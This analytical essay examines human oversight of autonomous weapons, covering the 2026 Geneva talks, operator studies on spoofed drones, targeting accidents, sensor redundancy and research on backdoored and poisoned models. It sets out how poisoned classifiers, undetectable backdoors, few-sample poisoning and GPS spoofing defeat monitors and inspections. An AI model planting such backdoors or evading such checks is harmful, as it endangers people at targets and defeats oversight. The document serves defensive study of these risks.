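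The five-second rule fits poorly with the paper's own evidence. The paper puts the minimum for a basic grasp of the situation at roughly three seconds, with useful gains up to about seven. One of the two studies it cites for this concerned drivers of automated cars. It also says that when an engagement lasts ten seconds or less, the difference between manual and automatic control becomes meaningless. The group does call the rule a bare minimum that doesn't guarantee real oversight.

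If a classifier has been poisoned, an operator who looks at its false label for five seconds adds almost no protection. Certification might protect more, because someone would have to examine the training data before the purchase.

### What states agreed in Geneva in 2026

States discuss autonomous weapons mainly under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, a 1980 treaty with 128 parties. They decide by consensus, so one state can block a new rule. A group of government experts met formally for 30 days between 2024 and 2026 to work on elements for a possible instrument, and adopted its report on 4 September 2026.

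The report affirms that compliance with international law requires human control and judgement, according to Human Rights Watch's *UN Talks on Killer Robots Ends with Calls for Negotiations Growing* (2026). States interpret those words very differently. Türkiye said in the final session, according to a United Nations transcript, that the words create no new legal standard and don't require constant direct control. It also said that a system may act by itself within mission parameters that a person has authorised, which is essentially the argument for preset limits. The United States had objected in 2025 that "human judgment and control" was a new term and not an existing legal requirement, as Reaching Critical Will's *CCW Report, Vol. 13, No. 3* records. Russia wants each state to choose its own form of control.

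In August the ICRC called it essential to keep the draft's requirements of predictability, reliability, traceability and explainability, but the final text mentions none of them. Human Rights Watch names Russia and the United States among the states that weakened the text. One delegation gave a more technical explanation in a United Nations transcript, saying that it was difficult to use terms with separate technical meanings. It still wanted systems to be predictable and explainable enough to inform human judgement. The group's chair said the report does require that people can understand a weapon's use and expected effects, according to the automatic transcript in the United Nations' *Seventh Review Conference of the High Contracting Parties*. That requirement may help, but it is vaguer than a duty to show that the weapon is reliable.

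Protection against hacking and spoofing received even less attention. An earlier draft, the GGE on LAWS's *Rolling text* (2025), covered realistic simulations, biased data, automation bias and timely deactivation. It also said that a system should not be able to change its mission parameters significantly without human intervention, but it contained nothing specific about an enemy changing them, about false signals or about poisoned data. Neither the chair nor Human Rights Watch mentioned any such protection when summarising the final report.

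The Review Conference in November did not fill these gaps. It ended early on 21 November and gave the experts two years to develop an instrument and recommend whether it should be binding, according to Anews' *UN sees progress on autonomous weapons regulation* (2026). It did not authorise them to negotiate a binding treaty. Khaama Press, relaying Reuters, reports that around 100 countries wanted binding rules fairly soon and that the United States, Russia and Israel opposed the plan. The UN's disarmament chief, Izumi Nakamitsu, said a binding instrument was still possible. The ICRC regretted the outcome and pointed to a resolution that 163 states had supported in a UN General Assembly committee the month before.

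### Defence against missiles and attacks on people

Critics of a ban point out that navies and armies have trusted automatic air defences for decades. A ship that had to prove its gun reliable against every possible deception might have to go without one. The worst-case comparison supports them here. Needlessly holding fire carries a loss of 300 for the ship, so not firing has the worse possible result, and the commander who grounded the drone should switch the gun on.

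Many supporters of a ban can accept this. The ICRC's proposal would let a weapon fire at missiles by itself but not select people as targets. Americans for Responsible Innovation distinguishes older systems such as Aegis and Patriot, which follow fixed rules that engineers can trace, from trained models, whose rules emerge from their data.

The Patriot accidents of 2003 happened even though the system followed traceable rules. After a battery shot down a British Tornado, the US Army kept launchers on standby so that firing would need a deliberate human step. Later a tactical director ordered launchers to "ready", intending only to prepare them, and the system automatically engaged and hit another friendly aircraft. Engineers could have explained exactly why this happened, but the director either did not know or had forgotten that the order could trigger an engagement.

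Bad data can also cause a weapon meant only for objects to attack people. Holland Michel told Popular Science that if a weapon meant only for machines has incomplete data about a building and attacks personnel as a result, "you're back to square one". Limiting weapons to objects is therefore safest where few people could be hit by mistake, such as the open sea.

### Opponents who will not wait

Restraint puts a side at a military disadvantage if its opponents do not practise it too. Russia told the other parties in September that it saw no convincing case for new restrictions and expected large advantages from autonomous weapons. The advantage is probably largest when jamming cuts the radio link.

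Americans for Responsible Innovation replies that autonomy is most useful in the same conditions that make it most dangerous, since an enemy who jams the communications link also cuts off the person who could stop a mistake. An enemy who can predict or corrupt a system can also turn it against its owner. This reply is convincing for a weapon that is easy to deceive, but much less so for one that an enemy can fool only occasionally, because an army might accept some wrong targets and still win the battle.

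A treaty would restrain opponents too if states could check that others obeyed it, but checking would be difficult. A drone that needs human approval and one that doesn't may differ by a single software setting. Inspectors would probably need a weapon's source code and training data to judge whether it was reliable, but Türkiye insisted that the experts' report should not require anyone to share either. A ban on attacking people might be easier to enforce, since investigators can sometimes work out afterwards what a weapon was aiming at.

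Delaying rules until there is better evidence also carries a risk. *Hands on the Trigger* argues that rules become harder to impose once a programme has supporters and armed forces depend on the weapon.

### People who act on the same bad data

People approved the strike on the school in Minab, so a ban on autonomous weapons would not have prevented it. If unverifiable data is a reason not to let a drone attack, it is also a reason not to let a pilot attack who has only the same data.

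Supporters can still cite the concerns about fleet-wide errors and responsibility that underlie the case for human approval. Both are reasons to treat machines more strictly than people, but neither makes a human decision based on a false record any safer for the people at the target. A force that refuses to send a drone to coordinates because it can't verify them should also refuse to send a crewed aircraft, unless the crew will be able to see what is there.

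## Whether people notice bad data and faulty software

Seeing what is at the target protects the people there only if the observer notices that something is wrong. The four views differ more sharply on the factual question of how often people notice than on any principle. In the expected-loss calculation, an operator who caught 60% of corrupted cases was sometimes the best choice, but one who caught only 10% never was. Defenders of human approval in effect assume the higher rate, and supporters of preset limits assume the lower one. Both rates were invented for the calculation, but researchers have measured something similar in simulators.

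### Checking where a drone really is

The Duke University group tested whether people could do a location check at all before working out when to ask operators for one. In *Human augmentation of UAV cyber-attack detection*, Zhu, Elfar and colleagues (2018) recruited 36 people aged 19 to 34, half of whom had little experience of video games. Each ran two simulated 18-minute missions, one with three drones and one with six. When a drone reached a target, the operator counted the road intersections in its camera image. The operator also had to steer the drones around 21 hazard areas that appeared and vanished at random.

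Now and then a false satellite signal sent a drone 30 to 60 degrees off its heading, while the map showed a false position. Ten to 20 seconds later, a message warned the operator that the drone might be under attack. Seven of the 15 warnings each person received were false alarms. To tell whether a warning was real, the operator had to compare the camera picture with the map. If the two didn't match, the operator could override the drone and send it home.

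Operators recognised 78% of the real attacks and 84% of the false alarms. In 47 of the 72 sessions (65%), they judged more than 80% of the warnings correctly, after only a tutorial and a practice session. The abstract says that only 17% of participants lost a drone through a wrong judgement, but this seems to be a mistake. According to the paper, 12 people lost at least one drone, which is a third of the participants. The 17% figure seems to come from dividing 12 by the number of sessions.

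These are good results for beginners with other work to do, but an operator's all-clear still carries a lot of risk. Of the 15 warnings, 8 were real, and operators missed 22% of those, or about 1.8. They correctly dismissed 84% of the 7 false alarms, or about 5.9. So nearly one in four of the drones that a typical operator cleared was under attack (1.8 of 7.7). With these measured rates and the invented loss values from the expected-loss calculation, relying on the operator gives a lower expected loss than the fallback only while the chance of corruption is below about 41%. In the experiment, that chance was 53% once a warning had appeared, so an armed drone should have gone home without waiting for the operator's verdict.

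Doubling the number of drones from three to six did not significantly reduce detection, but damage to the drones from hazard areas rose from 9.6 units to 31.4. The extra workload worsened steering in this case. On a real mission, it might worsen the checking of targets instead.

People who took longer over their checks were wrong more often. Hard cases probably take longer and also produce more mistakes, so this result doesn't show that giving operators two minutes instead of 30 seconds would do harm. Accuracy may also have depended on what people looked at. Checks based on unusual road patterns were right 86% of the time, compared with about 80% for coastlines and distinctive buildings. A follow-up paper, *Operator Strategy Model Development in UAV Hacking Detection* (Zhu, Cummings and colleagues, 2019), identified two main ways of searching for evidence of an attack and found no significant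 difference in accuracy between them.

The 78% figure comes from unusually favorable conditions. The software told operators which drone to suspect and roughly when. The camera picture was always genuine, so everyone had an independent check. The drones also turned sharply, whereas a careful attacker would divert one gradually. The researchers deliberately did not test whether operators would have noticed anything without a warning. They measured how well people investigate a problem after being alerted to it, but the operator looking at a bus with a painted roof gets no alert.

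### When no warning comes

Researchers working on Sentinel, the separate computer that watches a drone for signs of attack, did test that situation. In *Operator Suspicion and Human-Machine Team Performance under Mission Scenarios of Unmanned Ground Vehicle Operation*, Gay, Horowitz and colleagues (2019) put 32 US Air Force officers through eight scenarios with a remotely controlled ground vehicle. In some scenarios Sentinel stayed silent during an attack, and in others it raised an alert when nothing was wrong.

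The officers handled false alerts very well, and the researchers rated 95.3% of their responses as highly desirable. Attacks without an alert were harder. The officers became more suspicious and looked for more information, so they had noticed something, but they took longer to respond and disagreed widely about what to do. The researchers rated 17.2% of these responses as less desirable and counted 21.9% as over-reliance on the system. Depending on how much those groups overlap, between about a fifth and two fifths of the responses were poor.

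A defender of human approval can point out that trained officers sensed trouble that a dedicated monitor had missed. A sceptic can reply that sensing trouble did not reliably lead to a good decision, and that the more suspicious officers performed worse overall. I would be careful with that last finding, because a difficult scenario could cause both suspicion and poor performance.

An alert alone did not make the officers suspicious, but an alert during an actual attack did, presumably because they could then find something that confirmed it. Gay's dissertation on the same line of research, *Operator Suspicion and Detection/Response to Cyber-Attacks on Unmanned Systems*, suggests that alerts can prompt operators to search more widely for information, and that this search can make them suspicious. An alert is therefore most useful to an operator who can check an independent source. If the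 map, the label and the video all come through the compromised drone, the search may well turn up nothing and reassure the operator.

In a master's thesis from Tallinn, *Ghost Injection Attack on Automatic Dependent Surveillance-Broadcast Equipped Drones*, Alhaddad (2021) asked 50 people to fly a simulated drone carrying a donor organ to a hospital. Of these, 39 had no flying experience, and none had reason to expect an attack. They knew that a delay could kill the patient. A few minutes into the flight, they received a message that an aircraft was approaching and that they should land immediately. The message appeared twice more, at half-minute intervals. In the scenario, the aircraft did not exist, and an attacker had faked the unencrypted position reports that aircraft broadcast and some drones receive.

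Of the 41 people in the analysis, 20 landed and 21 flew on. Alhaddad excluded eight others who flew on, because they said the scenario was not realistic enough to show what they would really do. If they are included, 29 of 49 people ignored the warning. One more participant landed before it appeared.

The roughly half of participants who continued did not necessarily detect the deception. Some said that the drone's camera showed no other aircraft, which is an independent check but a weak one, since a camera can't see in every direction. Others said that the mission was more important, and they might have ignored a real aircraft too. Nobody in the experiment met a real aircraft, so it's impossible to tell from the results which people saw through the deception and which disregard warnings.

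The split also closely followed nationality. All 17 Estonians in the analysis landed, while 21 of the 24 people from other countries flew on. Flying experience made no detectable difference. Alhaddad suggests that nationality may affect whether people put the task or the rules first, but the other countries contributed only one to three people each. A detection rate from one group of volunteers may therefore not apply to another country's drone operators.

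Even professionals who doubt a false warning can react in a way that helps the attacker. Alhaddad summarises a 2020 study by Matthew Smith and colleagues in which 30 pilots in a simulator saw fake aircraft on their collision-avoidance system. Twenty-six reduced the system's sensitivity and 11 turned it off. All 30 said they would do the same in a real aircraft. These changes stopped the false warnings but also removed some of the pilots' protection against real collisions. An enemy who repeatedly sets off a drone's spoofing alarm may likewise get the operator to disable it, and then start the real spoofing.

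### A machine that is usually right

A corrupted military system will often have worked well for months, which may make its errors harder to catch. Psychologists have studied this problem using decision aids that fail occasionally. The failures in these studies are ordinary faults rather than enemy action, but the operator faces much the same difficulty.

In *Effects of Imperfect Automation on Decision Making in a Simulated Command and Control Task* (Rovira, McGarry and Parasuraman, 2007), 18 people used automated aids to choose targets and the units to engage them. One aid only organised the relevant information, while three others recommended decisions in different ways. The aids were right either 80% or 60% of the time. When the 80% reliable aids failed, people made worse choices with a recommendation than with organised information alone. At 60% reliability, failures of either kind of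 aid led to worse choices. The researchers concluded that designers who can't guarantee correct recommendations should help people inspect the underlying data instead.

*Human Performance Consequences of Stages and Levels of Automation* (Onnasch, Wickens and colleagues, 2014) later combined 18 experiments and found a similar pattern. More automation improved routine performance but made people worse at coping when the automation failed. This harm was most likely where automation moved from analysing information to selecting an action. On the drone, that is the step from labelling a vehicle "launcher" to recommending an attack on it.

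So a force could reduce automation bias by removing the recommendation and leaving the label. This would do little against a poisoned classifier, because the label itself is false.

Wickens and Dixon (2007), in *The Benefits of Imperfect Diagnostic Automation*, pooled results from 20 studies and estimated that an aid less than about 70% reliable was worse than none. Reliability mattered more when people were busy, apparently because they kept depending on a poor aid to save effort for their other tasks.

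Requiring 70% accuracy would be a bad purchasing standard for systems whose data may be corrupted. The poisoned classifier that mislabels every ambulance and school bus would easily meet that standard, because it is 99% accurate overall. The operator would also learn to trust it from its record.

That trust can be reasonable. Suppose an operator has seen the classifier get 200 labels right and none wrong. Laplace's rule of succession, a standard rule of thumb for estimating the chance of an event that has not yet happened, puts the chance that the next label is wrong at 1 in 202. The operator then glimpses what looks like a row of windows, which is 20 times as likely with a bus as with a launcher. This raises the odds of a mistake from 1:201 to 20:201, a probability of about 9%. Under the invented values used earlier, attacking is the better choice until that probability passes 17%, so an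 operator who reasons properly from experience will attack and destroy the bus.

The calculation is wrong because the 200 correct labels are not a fair sample of what the classifier will do next. An opponent who chooses when the classifier fails has made sure of that. Telling operators to be more careful won't fix the error. They need to see convincing false labels in training, so that their experience includes the kind of failure an opponent would cause.

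Knowing more about AI may help, although a little knowledge could make matters worse. *Bending the Automation Bias Curve* (Michael Horowitz and Lauren Kahn, 2024) reports an experiment in which 9,000 adults in nine countries tried to identify aircraft with advice from a person or an AI system. Those with the least experience of AI were slightly inclined to distrust it. Automation bias appeared among people who knew somewhat more, then levelled off among the most knowledgeable. The participants were members of the public and no lives depended on their answers, so officers may not show the same pattern. If they do, a one-day introduction to AI could make some operators more credulous.

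The older experiments used much simpler aids than current AI models, which can produce fluent arguments for their recommendations. Those arguments might help an operator find the weak point in the reasoning, or they might just make the recommendation more persuasive. We can't tell which from the results above.

### Six cases with lives at stake

Distrust of a machine can also kill people. In *Trust in the Machine*, a paper for the US Naval War College, Montgomery (2019) imagines a destroyer in the South China Sea whose captain has set Aegis, its combat system, to require an operator's permission before firing. When supersonic missiles arrive, the crew has less than five seconds to respond, and the ship is lost. Montgomery, a naval officer, argues that policymakers overestimate both the time available and the quality of human judgement. She says sailors learn in peacetime to trust people over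 the machine and may have to do the reverse to survive in war. The story is fiction, so it illustrates a possible failure but is not evidence of how often one would happen.

The best-known real accident involving Aegis gives her view some support. On 3 July 1988, the cruiser USS Vincennes was fighting Iranian gunboats in the Persian Gulf when it shot down Iran Air Flight 655, killing all 290 people aboard. The US Navy's investigation found that Aegis had correctly tracked the airliner as it climbed, but crew members reported that it was descending towards the ship. The captain, with only minutes to decide, believed them. The commander of a nearby frigate, USS Sides, had judged the same aircraft not to be a threat. The case gives strong reason to doubt that people will read correct data correctly, but it doesn't show whether they notice corrupt data, because the data was sound.

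In March 2003, a US Patriot battery's software wrongly classified a British Tornado returning to base in Kuwait as an anti-radar missile. The battery had not received the aircraft's identification signal. It also lacked its own data link to headquarters, which might have shown the crew more of the air traffic. The crew had about a minute to decide and almost no information besides the wrong classification. A person approved the shot, which killed both airmen. A US Defense Science Board review later observed that Patriot operators had learned to trust the system's software.

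Accident records rarely show two crews facing the same fault in the same aircraft, but those of the Boeing 737 MAX do. On 28 October 2018, a Lion Air crew took off with a faulty sensor that made the aircraft appear to be pitched about 21 degrees too high. MCAS, software that could push the nose down, relied on that one sensor. The crew, with an extra pilot in the cockpit, switched off the electric trim and landed safely. The next morning, another crew took off in the same aircraft with the same fault, did not switch off the trim, and crashed, killing 189 people. The first flight shows that a crew could handle the error, though the extra pilot may have made the difference, and two flights can't show how often other crews would cope. According to Indonesian investigators, the first crew's maintenance report left out important details, so the second crew didn't know what the first had learned.

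Five months later, after Boeing had publicised the procedure, an Ethiopian Airlines crew did switch off the trim. They were going too fast to turn the stabiliser by hand, restored the electric power, and crashed, killing 157 people. They had noticed the problem and had the right to stop it, but lacked the practical ability to do so.

On 7 May 1999, NATO aircraft bombed the Chinese embassy in Belgrade and killed three people. CIA officers had meant to hit a Yugoslav arms agency but used an unsuitable method to work out its position from a street address. The databases that should have caught the mistake still listed the embassy at the address it had left in 1996. CIA director George Tenet told Congress that an intelligence officer had doubted the target and raised questions beforehand, but the attack went ahead.

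Something similar happened before the strike on the school in Minab. US Central Command officers created the coordinates from outdated Defense Intelligence Agency data, according to a preliminary inquiry described in Oman Observer's *U.S. at fault in Strike on School in Iran, Preliminary Inquiry Says* (2026). The Free Press Journal's *Minab School Strike*, citing a Bloomberg investigation, reports that commercial satellite pictures from 2018 showed a football field and brightly painted structures at the site. Zee News' *US analyst flagged Iran school years before strike* reports that an analyst flagged the site in 2019 and others reviewed the building in later years, but nobody updated the main database.

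The pace of the strikes then made the error much less likely to be caught. American forces hit more than 1,000 targets in the first 24 hours. The Maven targeting system let staff do in minutes much of the preparation that had taken hours, and nobody from the teams responsible for reducing civilian harm reviewed the site, according to Zee News' *Did AI and preventable intelligence errors cause the Minab school strike*.

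A UN fact-finding mission gives a somewhat different explanation. It says the United States relied on inadequately verified intelligence that a senior Iranian commander was at the site, according to The Straits Times' *UN mission finds grounds to believe US committed war crimes in Iran*. Both explanations could be true, and in both the people who approved the strike acted on information they had not checked. The Pentagon's findings might resolve the difference, but in October officials planned to withhold them until after the November elections, according to The Straits Times' *Pentagon plans to hold report on Iran school strike past November midterms*.

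| Case | What was wrong | Who held authority | Who had independent information | Did it help? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| USS Vincennes, 1988 | The crew misread correct radar data | The ship's captain | The commander of USS Sides, who had made his own assessment | No |
| Chinese embassy, 1999 | The target's location and the embassy's recorded address | US and NATO commanders | An intelligence officer with doubts, and anyone who knew the new address | No, the doubts did not stop the attack |
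| Patriot and Tornado, 2003 | The software's classification of the aircraft | The battery's crew | Possibly headquarters, through a link the battery lacked | No |
| Lion Air, 2018 | One sensor, which MCAS relied on | The pilots, with MCAS moving the stabiliser | The pilots, from a second sensor and the other set of instruments | Yes on the first flight, no on the second |
| Ethiopian Airlines, 2019 | One sensor, which MCAS relied on | The pilots, with MCAS moving the stabiliser | The pilots, from a second sensor and the other set of instruments | Partly, but they could not recover |
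| Minab school, 2026 | An old record, and perhaps a report about a commander | US commanders | Analysts who had seen changes, and anyone with recent pictures | No |

In most of these cases, someone who was not making the final decision had a reason for doubt. A detection rate should therefore also measure whether such doubts reach the person deciding and are acted on. An analyst who spots a school in 2019 has detected the error, but the children are safe only if the observation reaches the targeting database and a commander then acts on it. If people notice 80% of errors, half of their reports reach the person in charge, and that person acts on half of those, the system stops only 0.8 × 0.5 × 0.5, or 20%, of errors. The Duke figure of 78% covers the first step and an easy version of the others, since the person who noticed the attack could also send the drone home.

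This table leaves out the errors that people caught, because accident investigators begin with a failure. Suppose planners review 1,000 targets, 20 of them based on bad records, and catch 18. The two they miss may be in the news for months, while the only record of the other 18 is a few deleted lines in a database. The F-15E crew that steered its weapon away from a Serbian church is known mainly because somebody wrote about it.

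Hindsight also makes the ignored warning look more useful than it was. In an organisation with thousands of analysts, somebody probably doubts plenty of correct targets, so a commander who stopped for every doubt would stop constantly. To judge whether the doubter in the Belgrade case deserved more attention, we would need to know how often such doubts turn out to be right, which we can't learn from the accident report.

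### Testing operators who expect nothing

These accidents cannot provide a reliable value for *h*, the share of corrupted cases that operators catch. An experiment could, if the participants were the people who would actually operate the system and did not know that corruption was coming. Most existing experiments do not meet both conditions. Surprise matters a great deal. Alhaddad mentions a test in which 20 pilots handled an emergency less well when it took them by surprise, even though they knew the procedure.

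Researchers can surprise each operator only once, because everyone in the room is on guard after the first false target. If each operator therefore supplies a single result, distinguishing a 60% detection rate from an 80% rate takes roughly 80 operators in each group, assuming the usual 5% significance level and an 80% chance of finding the difference. With 32 people and a measured rate of 60%, the margin of error is about 17 percentage points either way. Most forces would be reluctant to take 160 qualified operators away from their work to compare two screen layouts.

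Drone units could test their operators during ordinary training exercises. Airports already insert fictitious weapons into the X-ray images of real luggage, which keeps screeners alert and shows how many they miss. In a drone exercise, one crew might get a school marked as a depot, another a position that slowly drifts, and a third a bus labelled as a launcher. Some operators would have a separate satellite photograph, and others only the drone's own feed. The exercise would also need plenty of genuine targets to measure how often operators reject correct data, because an operator who rejects everything has a perfect detection rate.

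The results should show which false targets people missed as well as how many. If operators catch 80% on average and their mistakes are independent, the chance that ten operators all accept the same false target is 0.2¹⁰, or about one in ten million. But operators would also average 80% if one kind of false target in five fooled everybody and the rest fooled nobody, and then the chance would be one in five. Scharre's argument for keeping people in charge of a fleet depends on operators' mistakes being closer to the independent case, and the experiments described here don't establish that they are.

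Operators and planners reject targets every day in a war. Armed forces could also record each rejection, along with what was later found at the site. These records would capture some of the errors people caught that accident reports leave out. They would show how often doubts were justified and whether commanders were right when they overruled them.

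## Whether machines can detect their own corruption

A machine can check its inputs many times a second without tiring, but it needs an independent source to check them against. The cheapest way to provide a comparison is to fit several copies of a component. Theory shows how many copies a system needs to withstand a given number of faulty or corrupted ones. However, a single fault or opponent can make all the copies fail together.

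### Five altimeters

Suppose a drone is flying at 500 metres with five altimeters. Three work and read 498, 500 and 501 metres, while two give false readings of 5,000. The average is about 2,300 metres, which is useless. The median, the middle reading when all five are in order, is 501. The median could lie above every good reading only if at least three of the five were false, so two false readings can do little harm however extreme they are.

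If a third altimeter also falsely reads 900 metres, the median becomes 900, and a program that looks for outliers will report the two working altimeters as faulty. In general, a median needs 2*f* + 1 sensors to withstand *f* false ones.

*Secure estimation and control for cyber-physical systems under adversarial attacks* (Fawzi, Tabuada and Diggavi, 2012) extends this result to systems whose sensors measure different things, such as position, speed and heading. In the paper's model, the system's state changes from one moment to the next by a known linear rule. Each sensor reports some combination of the quantities that make up the state, and an attacker can replace some sensors' readings with any numbers. The program collects readings over several steps and looks for the smallest set of false sensors that would explain them. For almost all such systems, it recovers the true state exactly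 if fewer than half the sensors are false, which allows two false sensors out of five but only one out of four. No method can guarantee recovery when half are false, because the readings could then fit two different states equally well.

The assumptions are demanding. The model must be exact, the good sensors must have no noise, and the attacker must control the same sensors throughout. The exact search also becomes impractical as the number of sensors grows. Fawzi and colleagues offer a faster method, but it may correct errors from fewer corrupted sensors.

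Some exceptions to "almost all" also matter for drones. A system can correct *q* false sensors only if any difference in its state shows up in more than 2*q* sensors. Suppose a drone finds its horizontal position with a satellite receiver and a camera that matches the ground to a stored map, and its other three sensors measure height, heading and speed. Moving the whole flight path two kilometres east changes only two of the five readings, so the drone can't correct even one false position sensor. It can detect that the receiver and the camera disagree but can't tell which is wrong.

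The drone has a record of its takeoff point, so a position estimate based on that point and its speed and heading can serve as a third source. If the error in that estimate can grow by half a metre a second, it may reach 300 metres after ten minutes, and a monitor has to tolerate that much to avoid false alarms. The monitor would miss a false drift slower than half a metre a second. The 200-metre limit in the example directive could also start blocking drones that are working properly after 400 seconds.

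### A drone that descended by mistake

A separate sensor helps only if the software keeps its readings separate. In *Drone Hack*, Shepard, Bhatti and Humphreys (2012) describe a test at White Sands Missile Range in June 2012. Their University of Texas team hovered an unmodified civilian drone, of a kind suited to police work, about 18 metres above the ground. From 620 metres away, they transmitted false GPS signals indicating that the drone was rising. Its autopilot compensated by descending, while a safety pilot stood by.

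The drone took its height measurements from an altimeter and ignored the height reported by GPS, so it should have been safe from this error. But its software also used the vertical speed from GPS to predict the next height. A simplified example with invented numbers shows why that matters. Each second, the software adds the reported climb to its last height estimate, then removes a tenth of the gap between the result and the altimeter reading. If false signals add 2 metres a second to the climb, the error *e* settles where

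*e* = 0.9 × (*e* + 2), so *e* = 18 metres.

The autopilot therefore flies 18 metres too low, which from that height means hitting the ground. The altimeter is correct the whole time, so a simple monitor that compared its raw reading with the final estimate would find a large and growing gap.

This test used civil signals. Shepard and colleagues thought the encrypted military signals would be extremely hard to spoof, though they mention a conjecture that an attacker might jam those signals and then spoof the civil ones if the drone falls back on them. They also list defences for civil receivers, none of them foolproof. A meter for unusual signal power usually misses a false signal that is only slightly stronger than the real one. A detector for distorted signals can mistake reflections for an attack, especially on a moving receiver. Comparing signals at several antennas adds cost. They also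 proposed digital signatures for civil signals, but these were then still years away.

Their article gives no detection or false-alarm rates for these defences, and a buyer would need both. A monitor that checks the position once a second makes 2,400 checks in a 40-minute flight. If each check has a 1 in 10,000 chance of a false alarm, independently of the others, the chance of at least one per flight is 1 − 0.9999²⁴⁰⁰, or 21%. A force that recalled the drone at every alarm would cut short about a fifth of its flights even with no enemy present. Reducing the chance per check to one in a million would lower that share to about 0.2%, but would probably require a looser tolerance, which would let a spoofer introduce larger position errors undetected.

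### Why agreement can need a fourth computer

A median works when one computer receives all the readings. When several computers must reach the same decision, a corrupt one can send different values to different computers. Lamport, Shostak and Pease (1982) described this as a problem of generals, some of them traitors, who must agree on an order by exchanging messages.

Suppose a lead drone sends "attack" or "return" to two others, which then tell each other what they received. The healthy drones must all do the same thing, and if the leader is healthy they must follow its order. Drone 1 receives "attack" from the leader, but drone 2 reports that the order was "return". Either drone 2 is corrupt and misreported the order, or the leader is corrupt and sent two different orders. Drone 1 has to attack if drone 2 is corrupt, but if the leader is corrupt, attacking is wrong because drone 2, also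 obeying the leader, will return. Drone 1 receives the same messages in both cases, so no rule can be right every time. Lecture notes from Imperial College London use the same case to show that three generals can't cope with one traitor.

Adding a fourth drone solves the problem. Each of the three followers passes the order it received to the other two, so each has three versions and takes the majority. If one follower is corrupt, each of the other two still has two correct versions. If the leader is corrupt, all three followers have the same three versions and make the same choice. In general, the group needs 3*f* + 1 members to tolerate *f* corrupt ones.

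Digital signatures remove the need for the fourth drone in this example. Drone 2 can't forge an order from the leader, and two conflicting orders that both carry the leader's signature show that the leader is corrupt. But a signature proves only who sent a message and that nobody has changed it since, so the outdated record of the school could carry a valid signature. Agreement among the drones also doesn't help if all four receive the same false satellite signal.

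### Twenty-seven programs, many of the same mistakes

These results establish how many false parts a system can withstand, not how many are likely to be false at once. If each of the five altimeters has a 1% chance of failing on a flight and the failures are independent, the chance that three or more fail is about 1 in 100,000. If there is also a 1 in 1,000 chance that ice blocks the air inlets of all five, the chance of losing the majority rises to about 1 in 1,000. It would still be about 1 in 1,000 with fifty altimeters of the same type. Pairing an air-pressure altimeter with a radar altimeter would at least let the drone detect the ice.

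Some engineers hoped to avoid shared software faults by having separate people write the same program and letting the versions vote. Knight and Leveson tested this idea in *An Experimental Evaluation of the Assumption of Independence in Multi-Version Programming* (1986). Students at two American universities wrote 27 versions of a program that decides from simulated radar data whether to launch an interceptor. Each version had to pass 200 tests before the researchers ran it on a million random cases and compared its results with those of another, heavily tested program.

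Six of the 27 programs never failed, and the worst was right more than 99% of the time. But two or more programs failed together on 1,255 cases. If failures had been independent, this would have happened on only about 126 cases, a figure calculated from the paper's test statistic. On two cases, eight programs failed together.

About half the faults occurred in more than one program, and the shared faults appeared at both universities. Four programmers compared the cosines of angles instead of the angles themselves, which gives wrong results in borderline cases because computers round numbers. The most experienced real-time programmer also made several of the shared mistakes. Knight and Leveson suggest that some parts of a problem may be harder, so different people make mistakes in the same places.

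Their result comes from one fairly short program written by students. Some supporters of the method criticised the experiment, and the two researchers responded in *A Reply to the Criticisms of the Knight & Leveson Experiment*. They had concluded only that the versions may be less reliable together than theory predicts, not that separate versions are useless.

AI can now write the versions cheaply. Ron, Baudry and Monperrus (2026), in *N-Version Programming with Coding Agents*, repeated the test with 48 programs written by AI coding agents using different models and three programming languages. Two or more programs failed together on 429 of a million cases, compared with about 115 expected by chance. Voting still cut the average number of failures from 387 for a single program to 131 for a group of three, and 11,844 of the 17,296 possible groups never failed.

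The groups varied widely around that average. The other 5,452 groups must have averaged about 416 failures each. Voting works very well until two members share a fault, which makes the majority wrong. An opponent who knows about the shared fault can try to trigger it every time.

AI models can also share errors when they answer questions. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) found that models often agree even when both are wrong, and that more accurate models agree more. In *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026), a majority vote of 15 models was right 84.3% of the time, while the best single model was right 90.5% of the time. At least one model was right on 98.4% of the questions, but the vote did not always select the right answer. These studies tested language models rather than target classifiers, but a force that checks one classifier with another trained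 on similar pictures may get much less protection than it expects.

### What inspectors can miss in code and models

People can read source code, but the machine runs a translation of it made by a program called a compiler. Thompson (1984), in *Reflections on Trusting Trust*, showed that a compiler can insert hidden behaviour as it translates. In his example, the altered compiler made the login program accept a secret password. It also recognised its own source code and reinserted the hidden behaviour whenever someone rebuilt the compiler, so an inspector could read every line of both programs' source code and find nothing wrong. Thompson added that the same kind of tampering could be done at a lower level, even in a chip's built-in code, where it would be harder still to find.

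Reading source code can still reveal ordinary mistakes, such as the protected-site check that stops after a thousand entries. A second compiler from an unrelated supplier can help expose Thompson's trick. Engineers use it to rebuild the suspect compiler from source, then compare what the two copies produce. The comparison fails if both compilers contain the same hidden behaviour.

A trained model is harder to inspect, because its behaviour depends on a mass of numbers that nobody wrote by hand. *Planting Undetectable Backdoors in Machine Learning Models* (Goldwasser, Kim and colleagues, 2022) proves two results about what a dishonest company could hide in a model it trains for a customer.

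The first result applies to any classifier. A customer who can only feed the model inputs and look at the outputs has no practical way to find even one input on which the backdoored model differs from a clean one. Someone with the secret key, however, can change the output for any input by altering that input slightly. In the second result, even a customer who can examine all the model's parameters and its training data can't tell whether it has a backdoor. But this stronger result covers only two simple kinds of model, not the many-layered networks common in image recognition. Like much of cryptography, both results assume that certain mathematical problems are too hard for any practical computer to solve.

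The stronger proof doesn't cover modern classifiers, so an inspector with full access might still find a backdoor in one, but the paper doesn't guarantee it.

An outside attacker who can only insert falsely labelled examples into the training data is in a weaker position. Kaneko (2026) proves in *Poisoning-Based Backdoors Are Not Cryptographic* that a defender can reconstruct the trigger for such a backdoor, given full access to the model and as many labelled examples as the attacker used. If training on those examples taught the model to recognise the trigger, the defender can run the same training to get a program that also recognises it. The attacker cannot prevent this by making the trigger too complicated for the defender to learn, because the model would not learn it either. Experiments with four language models agreed with the theory.

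However, the defender must first obtain those examples, and an army might get its first one when a drone attacks a bus. The proof also does not cover a supplier who alters the model's parameters directly or tampers with the randomness of training, as in the 2022 results.

### How little poison is enough

The most direct defence against poisoned data is to keep it out, but a small amount may be enough to corrupt a model. In *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples*, Souly, Rando and colleagues (2025) trained language models with 600 million to 13 billion parameters (adjustable numbers). They added documents to the training data that taught the models to produce gibberish after a certain phrase. One hundred of these documents were not enough to make this backdoor work at every model size, but 250 were, even though the largest model was trained on over 20 times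 more clean data than the smallest.

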